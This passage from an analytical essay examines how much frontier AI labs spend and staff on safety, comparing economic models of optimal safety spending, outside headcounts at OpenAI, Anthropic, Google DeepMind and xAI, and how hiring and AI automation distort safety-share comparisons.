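where N people each spend x, δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy and about 180 times a year's average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

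The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At the US average GDP of $85,000 per person, that is about $13,400 per person each year. The figure is so large because of the value placed on a life. If someone's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to them.

Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal spending of between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. It is lowest when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and highest when people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran ten million simulations with random values for the most uncertain assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in about a third of the runs.

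The answer is very sensitive to how effective spending is, and not in a simple way:

| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

A low safety share might be right either because safety spending hardly works and would be wasted, or because it works so well that a small amount achieves most of the benefit. Someone who knew only the share could not tell which reason applied.

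Jones's percentages are shares of GDP and do not apply to individual companies, so a lab that put 15.8% of its staff on safety would not be following Jones's advice. In the formula, risk depends on everyone's total spending, and the share of GDP only expresses how large that total should be. A lab deciding for itself would also tend to spend too little on safety, since it would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. Jones points to the large losses others would bear and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

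### Staff without compute

So far safety effort has been a single quantity, or compute alone. In practice a safety team needs both people and chips, and a lab can add one without the other. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses a simple production function for AI research:

research output = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Because the exponents add to 1, four times the staff with four times the compute gives four times the output. Four times the staff with the same compute gives only 2.14 times the output, so each person achieves about half as much as before and spends more of their time waiting for experiments to run. Doubling the staff while halving their compute leaves output almost unchanged, at 1.07 times the original.

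Estimates of how much AI speeds up research follow the same pattern. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress overall, partly because experiments also need compute. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that the company's research would go twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99. Both are informed guesses, though, and may rest on similar reasoning.

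In other formulas, a shortage of compute limits a team's output more severely. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, output can never exceed about 32 times its starting level while compute stays fixed, however many researchers join. Greenblatt's formula has no such ceiling. The data do not clearly favour either view. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of a general formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace compute in the first version but not in the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

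Nobody has shown that Greenblatt's exponents hold for safety research. Reading transcripts or writing a safety standard requires few chips, but studying the internals of a frontier model may require many. Anthropic has said that safety research often uses far less compute than training, which suggests a smaller exponent on compute for at least some of the work.

If the exponents did hold, hiring alone would be a very poor way to keep up. In the top row of the first table, safety effort had to grow eightfold to hold the hazard level constant. That would take about 44 times as many people if compute stayed fixed, or eight times as many if compute also grew eightfold. A safety team's headcount is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the team can use.

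### The numbers nobody has measured

Whether a constant share is enough depends on the sign of ε − β, and no one has directly measured either exponent. Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending but found none. The paper instead argues from history that technological danger seems to have grown over the past century, as has the share of output spent on safety, which in this formula means that ε must be larger than β. This argument is reasonable, but its evidence for growing danger includes the Doomsday Clock, which reflects the opinions of a panel. The exponents for nuclear weapons and climate change combined may also be a poor guide to those for AI.

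Aschenbrenner's hazard formula itself could be wrong. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) try a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each fourfold increase in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard instead of multiplying it. They also try a hazard with a fixed upper limit. Growth would be much less dangerous under either alternative, and a few decades of data might not be enough to distinguish them from Aschenbrenner's version.

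Gan writes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's model, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan worked backwards to this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

The results depend heavily on that figure. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard without delaying the lab by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Before any safety research, the hazard of operating the final model is 57 times the cap, so research must halve it 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, that takes at least 17.2 months of the 30 available. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no division of compute can meet both the cap and the limit on delay. Jones's simulations assume even more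 uncertainty, with the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

These quantities are hard to measure because the catastrophe has not happened. A lab can record how often its models misbehave in tests, and whether that rate falls as it does more safety work, but nobody knows how to convert the rate into a yearly chance of disaster. The exponents on labour and compute look easier to estimate, since labs have records of both. Estimating them would still require a measure of what safety research produces, and a count of papers or experiments would not show how much danger the work had removed.

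## Counts of safety staff

Several outsiders have tried to count the people who do safety work, though nobody has measured how much danger that work removes. The best-known estimate comes from Olson's Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

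The count of 373 safety staff is imprecise. Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and "safety" as undefined, and the term could cover jobs as different as alignment research, trust and safety, and policy. A stricter definition that removed 80 people would lower the share of staff to 2.7%, while a looser one that added 80 would raise it to 4.1%. The total headcount is also imprecise, since "more than 11,000" is only a minimum. With 12,000 staff, the same 373 people would make up 3.1%.

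The four companies are also organised differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own sales teams, while Google DeepMind can rely on the rest of Google for much of its sales, security and policy enforcement. A safety team of a given size is therefore a larger share of staff at Google DeepMind than at an independent lab doing the same work. But Google DeepMind also employs many researchers on scientific projects that have little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers the share. Without a figure for each company, it is unclear which effect is larger.

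A pooled share may not describe any of the companies in the pool. Suppose one company has 200 safety staff out of 4,500 and another has 3 out of 1,500. Their safety shares are 4.4% and 0.2%, but their pooled share is 3.4% (203 out of 6,000), the same as Olson's figure for the four labs. Mentat objects that the pooled figure makes the companies with the fewest safety staff look better than they are.

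### From 200 people to two or three

Mentat contrasts roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI with two or three at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is unclear whether Olson's total includes those two figures. If it does, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team was in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's app. xAI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

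Siddiqui and colleagues compare that team with the "dozens" of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. This comparison is fairer than 200 against three, because OpenAI's 200 are spread over several teams with different jobs. At xAI, a few senior leaders also oversaw product safety and model behaviour, and the social network X, with which xAI shared its image tools, had its own safety teams. A count as broad as OpenAI's would include at least some of those people. The gap would still be very large, since even two dozen people are eight times as many as three.

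The figure was also out of date by the time of Olson's column. Three of xAI's senior safety and model-behaviour staff announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. In January, xAI's chatbot Grok produced many sexualised images of real people, and the company then began recruiting for its safety team. The total in March could therefore have been higher or lower than in 2025.

One of the new vacancies was for a member of the technical staff focused on safety, whose work would include building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Whoever took the job would belong in a broad count of safety staff but not in a count of alignment researchers. Searching job titles for "safety" probably misses more people each year, because labs have been dividing safety into specialised roles that are closer to security engineering or product work.

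The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, several months after the recruiting began. This fits the Post's account, but xAI could have safety staff whom outsiders cannot see, and it had not answered the Institute's survey for that edition. Neither source gives xAI's total staff, so the share working on safety cannot be calculated from them.

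### McAleese's count of the field

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese published a count of the whole AI safety field, with more than a hundred entries, a few of which are labs. The total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 total is about three times Olson's count of 373 people.

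McAleese listed 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The list of non-technical organisations adds 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic's policy staff. xAI appears on neither list.

For the labs in Olson's pool, the technical entries add up to 85, which would be 0.8% of 11,000 staff. Adding the 20 governance staff brings the total to 105, or just under 1%. Olson's share is more than three times as high. Growth in the six months between the two counts explains very little of this gap, because McAleese found technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, which would raise 85 to about 94 in that time. Most of the difference must come from whom each of them counted and how.

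When a reader expressed surprise at the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese explained that the numbers were estimates of how many full-time people a lab would need to produce its published work, including its safety research agenda and papers. The estimates cover teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

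Estimating safety staff from published papers misses anyone whose work the lab keeps private. People who test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities and engineers who maintain safeguard classifiers may never appear on a paper. The estimate also depends on a guess about how much work each paper takes. A lab that publishes 20 safety papers a year needs 40 full-time researchers if each paper takes two person-years, but only 20 if each takes one.

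McAleese acknowledged another weakness of the count, that a lab may have many people who work on safety only some of the time. If 200 researchers each spent a quarter of their time on it, they would add 50 full-time equivalents, more than McAleese counted for all of Anthropic. The count leaves out a researcher who splits the week between ordinary model evaluations and new alignment methods. Including such people would require data on how they divide their time, which only the company could have.

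Readers also disputed the rest of the count. One, an academic who works on technical safety, argued that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out university researchers who do the same work without the label and wrongly includes employees who do other work. The academic expected the count to have missed more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field.

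By contrast, an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge complained that McAleese's figure for the centre, 25 full-time equivalents, was too high. The centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and the employee thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the figure to about six. McAleese replied that the non-technical figures involved guessing what fraction of each organisation worked on safety, and that some guesses may have been too high.

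The technical list also mistakenly includes Apart Research, a safety research group, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese found organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Readers pointed out that Chinese research institutes were largely missing.

Some errors make the count for the whole field too high and others make it too low, so they may partly cancel. The errors for the labs mostly make the count too low, because private work, part-time work and product safeguards all raise the true number above McAleese's. The 85 is therefore best read as a rough minimum for full-time technical safety research at three of Olson's four labs.

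### OpenAI's long-term safety staff in 2024

Employees can count safety staff whom outsiders can't identify. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In August 2024, he described a steady loss of the company's AGI safety staff, who worked on how to control artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI*, a report for Fortune (Goldman, 2024), gives his estimate that about 30 people had been doing this safety work and only about 16 were left, a fall of nearly half.

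The claim can be partly checked because Goldman names ten of the people who left. They include John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout.

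An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's numbers.

Sixteen of OpenAI's original 30 AGI safety researchers remained, but Goldman does not report how many new ones the company hired in the meantime. If it had hired 14, the total would be back at 30 and Kokotajlo's account of the departures would still be true. Replacing experienced researchers takes time, though, and losing a team's leaders probably matters more than a drop of two in headcount suggests.

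Kokotajlo also defined safety staff narrowly, leaving out people who worked on the safety of models OpenAI was already selling. That work overlaps with AGI safety research. According to Goldman, some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or helping to make biological weapons came from AGI safety researchers. A count of only the superalignment team would have fallen to zero when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, even though some of its remaining members moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

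### What companies have disclosed

The most authoritative count for any of these companies came out in court. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a copy of an entry in The Verge's live blog of the trial, gives Kolter's total and the teams behind it:

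- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team handles OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.
- The alignment team helps to train models to act in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

Kolter was in a good position to know, and a statement in court carries more weight than a columnist's estimate. However, his definition is broad. It includes work on guardrails and behaviour rules, which OpenAI would need even if it had no concern about catastrophe, since customers don't want a chatbot that insults them. The testimony, as reported, also does not separate full-time from part-time staff. Kolter and Kokotajlo each had some reason to prefer the definition they used. Kolter was answering questions about whether OpenAI had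 neglected safety, and Kokotajlo had left the company and become a critic of it.

Kolter also said that other teams now do some of the research previously done by the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which OpenAI dissolved. His statement doesn't specify how much of that research OpenAI stopped doing.

The list of teams soon went out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that, later in 2026, the company moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. The article argues for the change on the grounds that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while the people closest to the models never write the assessments. Whether or not that argument is right, the move makes safety staff harder to count. If 30 of the 200 had moved into product teams and kept doing the same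 work, a count by team would have fallen to 170. Those staff might also be less free to give bad news to a manager with a launch date, which a headcount would not show.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is a more regular source of official figures. The 2026 edition has nine questions under the heading "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams", and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, returned answers. The companies that reply vary between editions, so a given company's answers may be missing for some years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, lists a response from xAI and none from Meta, while the 2026 edition lists one from Meta and none from xAI.

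Survey answers also reflect how a company sees itself. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had published a safety framework, but the Institute could not find one online. In the same survey, xAI described its framework as substantially implemented, meaning that most of its policies and safeguards were fully in operation, although its safety team reportedly had two or three people that year. Both could be true if the framework required little or if other staff did the work, so answers about policies are a poor substitute for staff counts.

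A useful disclosure would give the number of full-time-equivalent staff doing each kind of safety work on a stated date, along with the company's total and research staff. Readers who do not count guardrails as safety work could then subtract the staff who work on them, and a company that reorganised its teams could show that the work had continued.

### OpenAI under narrow and broad definitions

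OpenAI is the best company for comparing definitions of safety staff because it has both narrow and broad counts. Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (March 2026) gives OpenAI's total staff as about 4,500. The table divides each safety count by that figure. The resulting shares are only approximate because a blog is a weak source for total staff and the safety counts are from different months.

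| What counts as safety staff | Safety count and date | Share of about 4,500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety research | 15 full-time equivalents (McAleese, September 2025) | 0.3% |
| Technical research and governance | 25 full-time equivalents (McAleese, September 2025) | 0.6% |
| All the teams Kolter listed, including guardrails and model policy | About 200 people (Kolter, May 2026) | 4.4% |

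The broadest share is 13 times the narrowest. OpenAI may well have hired safety staff between September and May, but hardly enough to explain a 13-fold difference. The rest comes from the definitions and from McAleese's reliance on published work. Olson's pooled 3.4% is much closer to the broad figure than to the narrow ones, which suggests that Olson also used a broad definition.

Kolter's list, as reported, does not mention security engineers or the staff who close abusive accounts. Counting them would raise the share above 4.4%, as would dividing the same 200 people by the number of research staff alone.

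Comparing counts from different years can produce contradictory trends if the definitions differ. Kokotajlo's 16 people in 2024 and Kolter's 200 in 2026 would imply that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than twelvefold in under two years, while Kokotajlo's original 30 and McAleese's 15 would imply that it had halved by 2025. Neither comparison is sound, because the only OpenAI figures that share a source and a definition are Kokotajlo's 30 and 16, which cover part of one year.

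These counts support only rough estimates for 2026, of around 200 people at OpenAI working on safety in a broad sense and probably a few dozen in a narrow sense. The second figure is a judgement that allows for the people McAleese's method misses, and it agrees with the "dozens" that Siddiqui and colleagues report for teams working on preventing major harms. OpenAI planned to nearly double its total staff by the end of the year, so even if an estimate of the share of staff working on safety was correct in March, it may have been wrong by December.

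### Safety's share of publications

Published research offers a check on staff counts that does not depend on job titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini Flash 3, an AI model, used only the titles to estimate how likely each item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic, though the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. The fall at Anthropic could mean that its product teams had begun to publish more, a possibility raised in the study, and the sample seems to have missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. A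 more basic problem is that labs publish safety research but keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret. A lab with 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects that published all of the former and 10 of the latter would show a safety share of 67% instead of the true 20%. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The study gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by a large team, so its trends are weak evidence about how many people at each company work on safety.

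## How hiring since 2022 distorts staff comparisons

Comparing staff shares across years requires a staff total for each year, and those totals have changed greatly. The Information reported that Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and grew to 300 later that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. The sources for 2026 are weaker. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, a page written for sales teams, gives Anthropic about 5,000 employees around June, and an Intelligibberish blog post estimates that OpenAI had 4,500 in March.

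| Company | Date | Total staff | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Intelligibberish |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 | The company's reported plan, not a count |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | The Information |
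| Anthropic | Around June 2026 | About 5,000 | ontargetish |
| Google DeepMind | Since April 2023 | No separate total | Its parent, Alphabet, reports staff for the whole group |

This section uses the early 2023 figures as estimates for the end of 2022. Between then and the 2026 counts, OpenAI's staff grew 12-fold and Anthropic's about 59-fold, or roughly 7% and 10% a month respectively. OpenAI's plan to have 8,000 people by the end of the year would continue its average pace.

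Subtraction gives only a loose bound on Google DeepMind's headcount. Olson's four labs had more than 11,000 staff in March 2026, so if OpenAI had 4,500, the other three had at least 6,500. At its average growth rate, Anthropic would have had about 3,700 that month, leaving at least 2,800 at Google DeepMind and xAI combined. An error of a few hundred in any of these estimates would change the remainder considerably.

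Press coverage of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus allows a rough check on the figure of 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which is the past twelve months' revenue divided by the latest annual headcount. With 5,000 employees, revenue over the twelve months would be $33 billion, which is plausible for a fast-growing company whose annualised revenue was already about $47 billion, according to ontargetish. But an annual headcount can be many months old, so the check is too rough to distinguish 5,000 employees from 4,000.

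Combining a safety headcount and a staff total from different dates also distorts safety shares. McAleese's figure of 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI is from September 2025, and dividing it by the company's March 2026 staff total gives 0.3%. If OpenAI grew steadily, it had about 3,000 staff in September, which would make the share 0.5%. At Anthropic's average growth rate, a six-month gap between the safety count and the staff total would make the share wrong by a factor of 1.8.

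### Sales and support hiring

Much of the recent hiring has been commercial. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, sorted the labs' job adverts by type of work. In early March 2026, sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier. At OpenAI they rose from 18% to 28%. Much of the increase came from technical jobs helping customers adopt AI, which grew from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

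A shift of this size lowers the safety share of new staff even if safety hiring stays the same. Suppose a lab hires 60 safety staff and 770 other people outside go-to-market roles, and that its hires match its openings. If 17% of hires are for go-to-market roles, it also hires 170 people for those, and safety makes up 6% of an intake of 1,000. If 31% are, it hires 373, and safety's share falls by a sixth, to 5% of an intake of about 1,200. OpenAI's shift would lower the share by about an eighth.

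These effects are modest. If the safety share of a lab's new hires halved in a year, growth in sales hiring on this scale would explain only a small part of the fall. But over several years, sales and support departments that barely existed in 2022 can grow into a large part of the staff, which has a much bigger effect on the safety share of the total.

The number of openings also doesn't show how many staff a team has. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or could not exist yet, and one advert might produce ten hires or none. A department that loses people quickly has to keep advertising to stay the same size. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development, for example, were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. The company planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year, so many of those adverts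 would have to produce several hires each, or the company would have to keep posting new ones.

Some differences in safety share between companies come from which jobs they keep in-house. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for human data work, such as labelling examples for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated labelling roles, since labs that use human labelling at scale tend to outsource it. If the hypothetical lab of 4,000 added 1,000 labellers to its payroll, its safety share would fall from 5% to 4%. OpenAI's chip designers similarly lower its safety share, while Anthropic had no openings for chip design.

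The share of OpenAI's staff working on safety could soon fall sharply as the company expands. Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff was about 4.4% of 4,500 people but would be 2.5% of 8,000. To keep the share at 4.4%, about 156 of the 3,500 new people would have to work on safety. If 100 did, the number of safety staff would grow by 50%, but their share would fall to 3.75%.

### Splitting one fall into two parts

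Safety staff as a share of all staff equals safety staff as a share of research staff multiplied by research staff as a share of all staff. Hiring salespeople lowers research's share of all staff, but safety's share of research staff falls only when safety grows more slowly than the rest of research. Calculating the two shares separately shows how much of a decline in the overall safety share comes from faster hiring outside research.

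The example below uses OpenAI's reported staff totals and Kolter's safety count. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of OpenAI's real staffing. The example also treats everyone in Kolter's count as research staff.

| Quantity | Late 2023 | Spring 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 770 | 4,500 | Reported |
| Research staff, including safety | 385 | 1,350 | Assumed |
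| Safety staff | 77 | 200 | 77 assumed, 200 from Kolter |
| Safety as a share of research | 20% | 14.8% | Calculated |
| Research as a share of all staff | 50% | 30% | Calculated |
| Safety as a share of all staff | 10% | 4.4% | Calculated |

Safety staff grew 2.6-fold, research staff 3.5-fold and everyone else 8.2-fold. If research had stayed at half of all staff, the safety share would have fallen from 10% to 7.4%, only because safety grew more slowly than research. By this reckoning, hiring outside research caused the remaining fall from 7.4% to 4.4%, or 3 of the 5.6 percentage points lost.

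The answer changes if the steps are taken in the other order. Hiring outside research would first take the share from 10% to 6%, which is 4 points, and slower safety growth would take away the other 1.6. Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn the product into a sum:

ln(4.44/10) = ln(14.8/20) + ln(30/50)

−0.81 = −0.30 − 0.51

Hiring outside research therefore accounts for 63% (0.51/0.81) of the fall, and slower growth in safety staff accounts for the other 37%. The slower safety growth matters more for risk because it leaves each safety researcher with more new capabilities work to keep up with.

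This result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of research staff. With 1,000 researchers in 2026 instead of 1,350, safety would still be 20% of research, and the whole fall in safety's share of staff would be a composition effect. With 2,250, research would still be half of all staff, and none of the fall would be a composition effect. A lab could show that its falling share was harmless by publishing its research headcount for both dates. "Everyone else" can also include security engineers and policy staff as well as sales staff, and a wider definition would count some of them as safety staff.

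### Small teams, mergers and new labels

Ordinary turnover can cause large swings in a company's early safety percentages, when it has few staff. If nine of Anthropic's 85 staff worked on safety at the start of 2023 (nine is an assumed number) and three of them left, the share would fall from 10.6% to 7.3%. At a company of 5,000 with 200 safety staff, three departures would lower the share by only 0.06 percentage points. At xAI, with a safety team of two or three, a single hire would raise the safety total by a half or a third.

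A young lab also tends to have an unusually high share of researchers, because it has little to sell. Anthropic, for example, first released Claude to the public in March 2023. Any comparison that starts before then is likely to show a fall in the share of staff doing every kind of research, including safety. Starting the comparison after the company had built a sales department would show its later choices more fairly, but would miss any earlier fall.

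A merger can suddenly change the share of a company's staff who work on safety. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind had 1,000 staff with 60 working on safety (6%), and Google Brain had 1,500 with 30 working on safety (2%). The merged company's share would be 3.6%. A chart that tracked only DeepMind before the merger and Google DeepMind after it would show the share falling by 40%, although all 90 safety staff kept their jobs. Combining the two groups' figures for the earlier years would show a constant 3.6%.

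A merger may also combine people who did similar work under different names. If 30 of the assumed Google Brain staff had studied how models fail but called it robustness research, and the new company moved them into a safety team, the share would rise to 4.8%, again without any change in anyone's work.

Internal reorganisations raise the same problem. In spring 2026, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers. Counting all of them as safety staff would add about three percentage points to the safety share of a 5,000-person staff, nearly as much as Olson's entire 3.4% figure for four labs.

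Some changes in job labels reflect changes in the work. The end of OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, involved departures as well as transfers. Anyone counting staff has to track individual people and what they spend their time on to distinguish a renamed job from a lost one.

### When agents do part of the research

Headcount measures effort best when each person does about as much as before. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one of the three measurements Anthropic published in September 2026, the share of its AI research and development performed by AI. Anthropic's figure for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February. At its average growth rate, the company's staff would have grown by about 80% over the same six months.

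Spending on agents is rising quickly at OpenAI too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Six months at that rate would be a 64-fold increase. That would not mean 64 times as much research, since people may use agents for less valuable tasks as the agents become easier to run. But none of the increase would appear in a staff list.

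It is difficult to measure how much coding agents add. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code as they used to. In METR's July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. His estimate is far below eight because coding is only part of research. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

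An experiment can measure productivity without judging the value of a line of code. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, to make a training script run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. Still, it shows that changing the model can nearly double what a person gets done in an hour on some kinds of work.

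If automation raised every team's output equally, safety totals would be misleading, but safety's share of staff would still match its share of output. The two shares differ when some teams gain more than others. Suppose that agents raise the output of the hypothetical lab's 200 safety staff by half and double that of its 600 other researchers. The safety team now does the work of 300 people and the others do the work of 1,200, so safety accounts for 20% of research output but 25% of research staff. If the gains were reversed, safety would account for about 31% of output.

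It is unclear whether safety or capabilities teams gain more from agents. Agents do best on tasks with a clear test of success, and much capabilities work has one, such as a benchmark score or the running time of a script. Whether a model has good motives is harder to score. But safety teams also do work that agents do well, such as sorting transcripts and writing tests, and a lab could give its safety team more agents than any other team.

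Extreme automation could make companies so small that one hire or departure would again noticeably change the safety share of staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction of research but companies of 100 do the work of organisations of 100,000. A safety team of five would be 5% of such a company, and one resignation would cut it to about 4%. The team's output would depend almost entirely on how many agents and how much compute the company let it use.

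### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on automation inside a lab comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent a little over eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

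METR finds that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

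That number depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the last figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

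METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

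The visit could also have produced a safety share, because METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An outside team with weeks of access would have been in a much better position to measure the division than anyone working from job titles and published papers.

### How much was compute?

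METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the compute researchers use to test ideas. If agents let researchers try more ideas, a lab has a strong incentive to give those researchers more chips for experiments. Some of the acceleration METR credits to AI would then be due to the extra chips.

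The argument uses Greenblatt's production function, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute. If AI doubles effective labour and the lab doubles its research compute to match, progress also doubles, with labour contributing 55% of the gain (in logarithms) and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% left for other causes.

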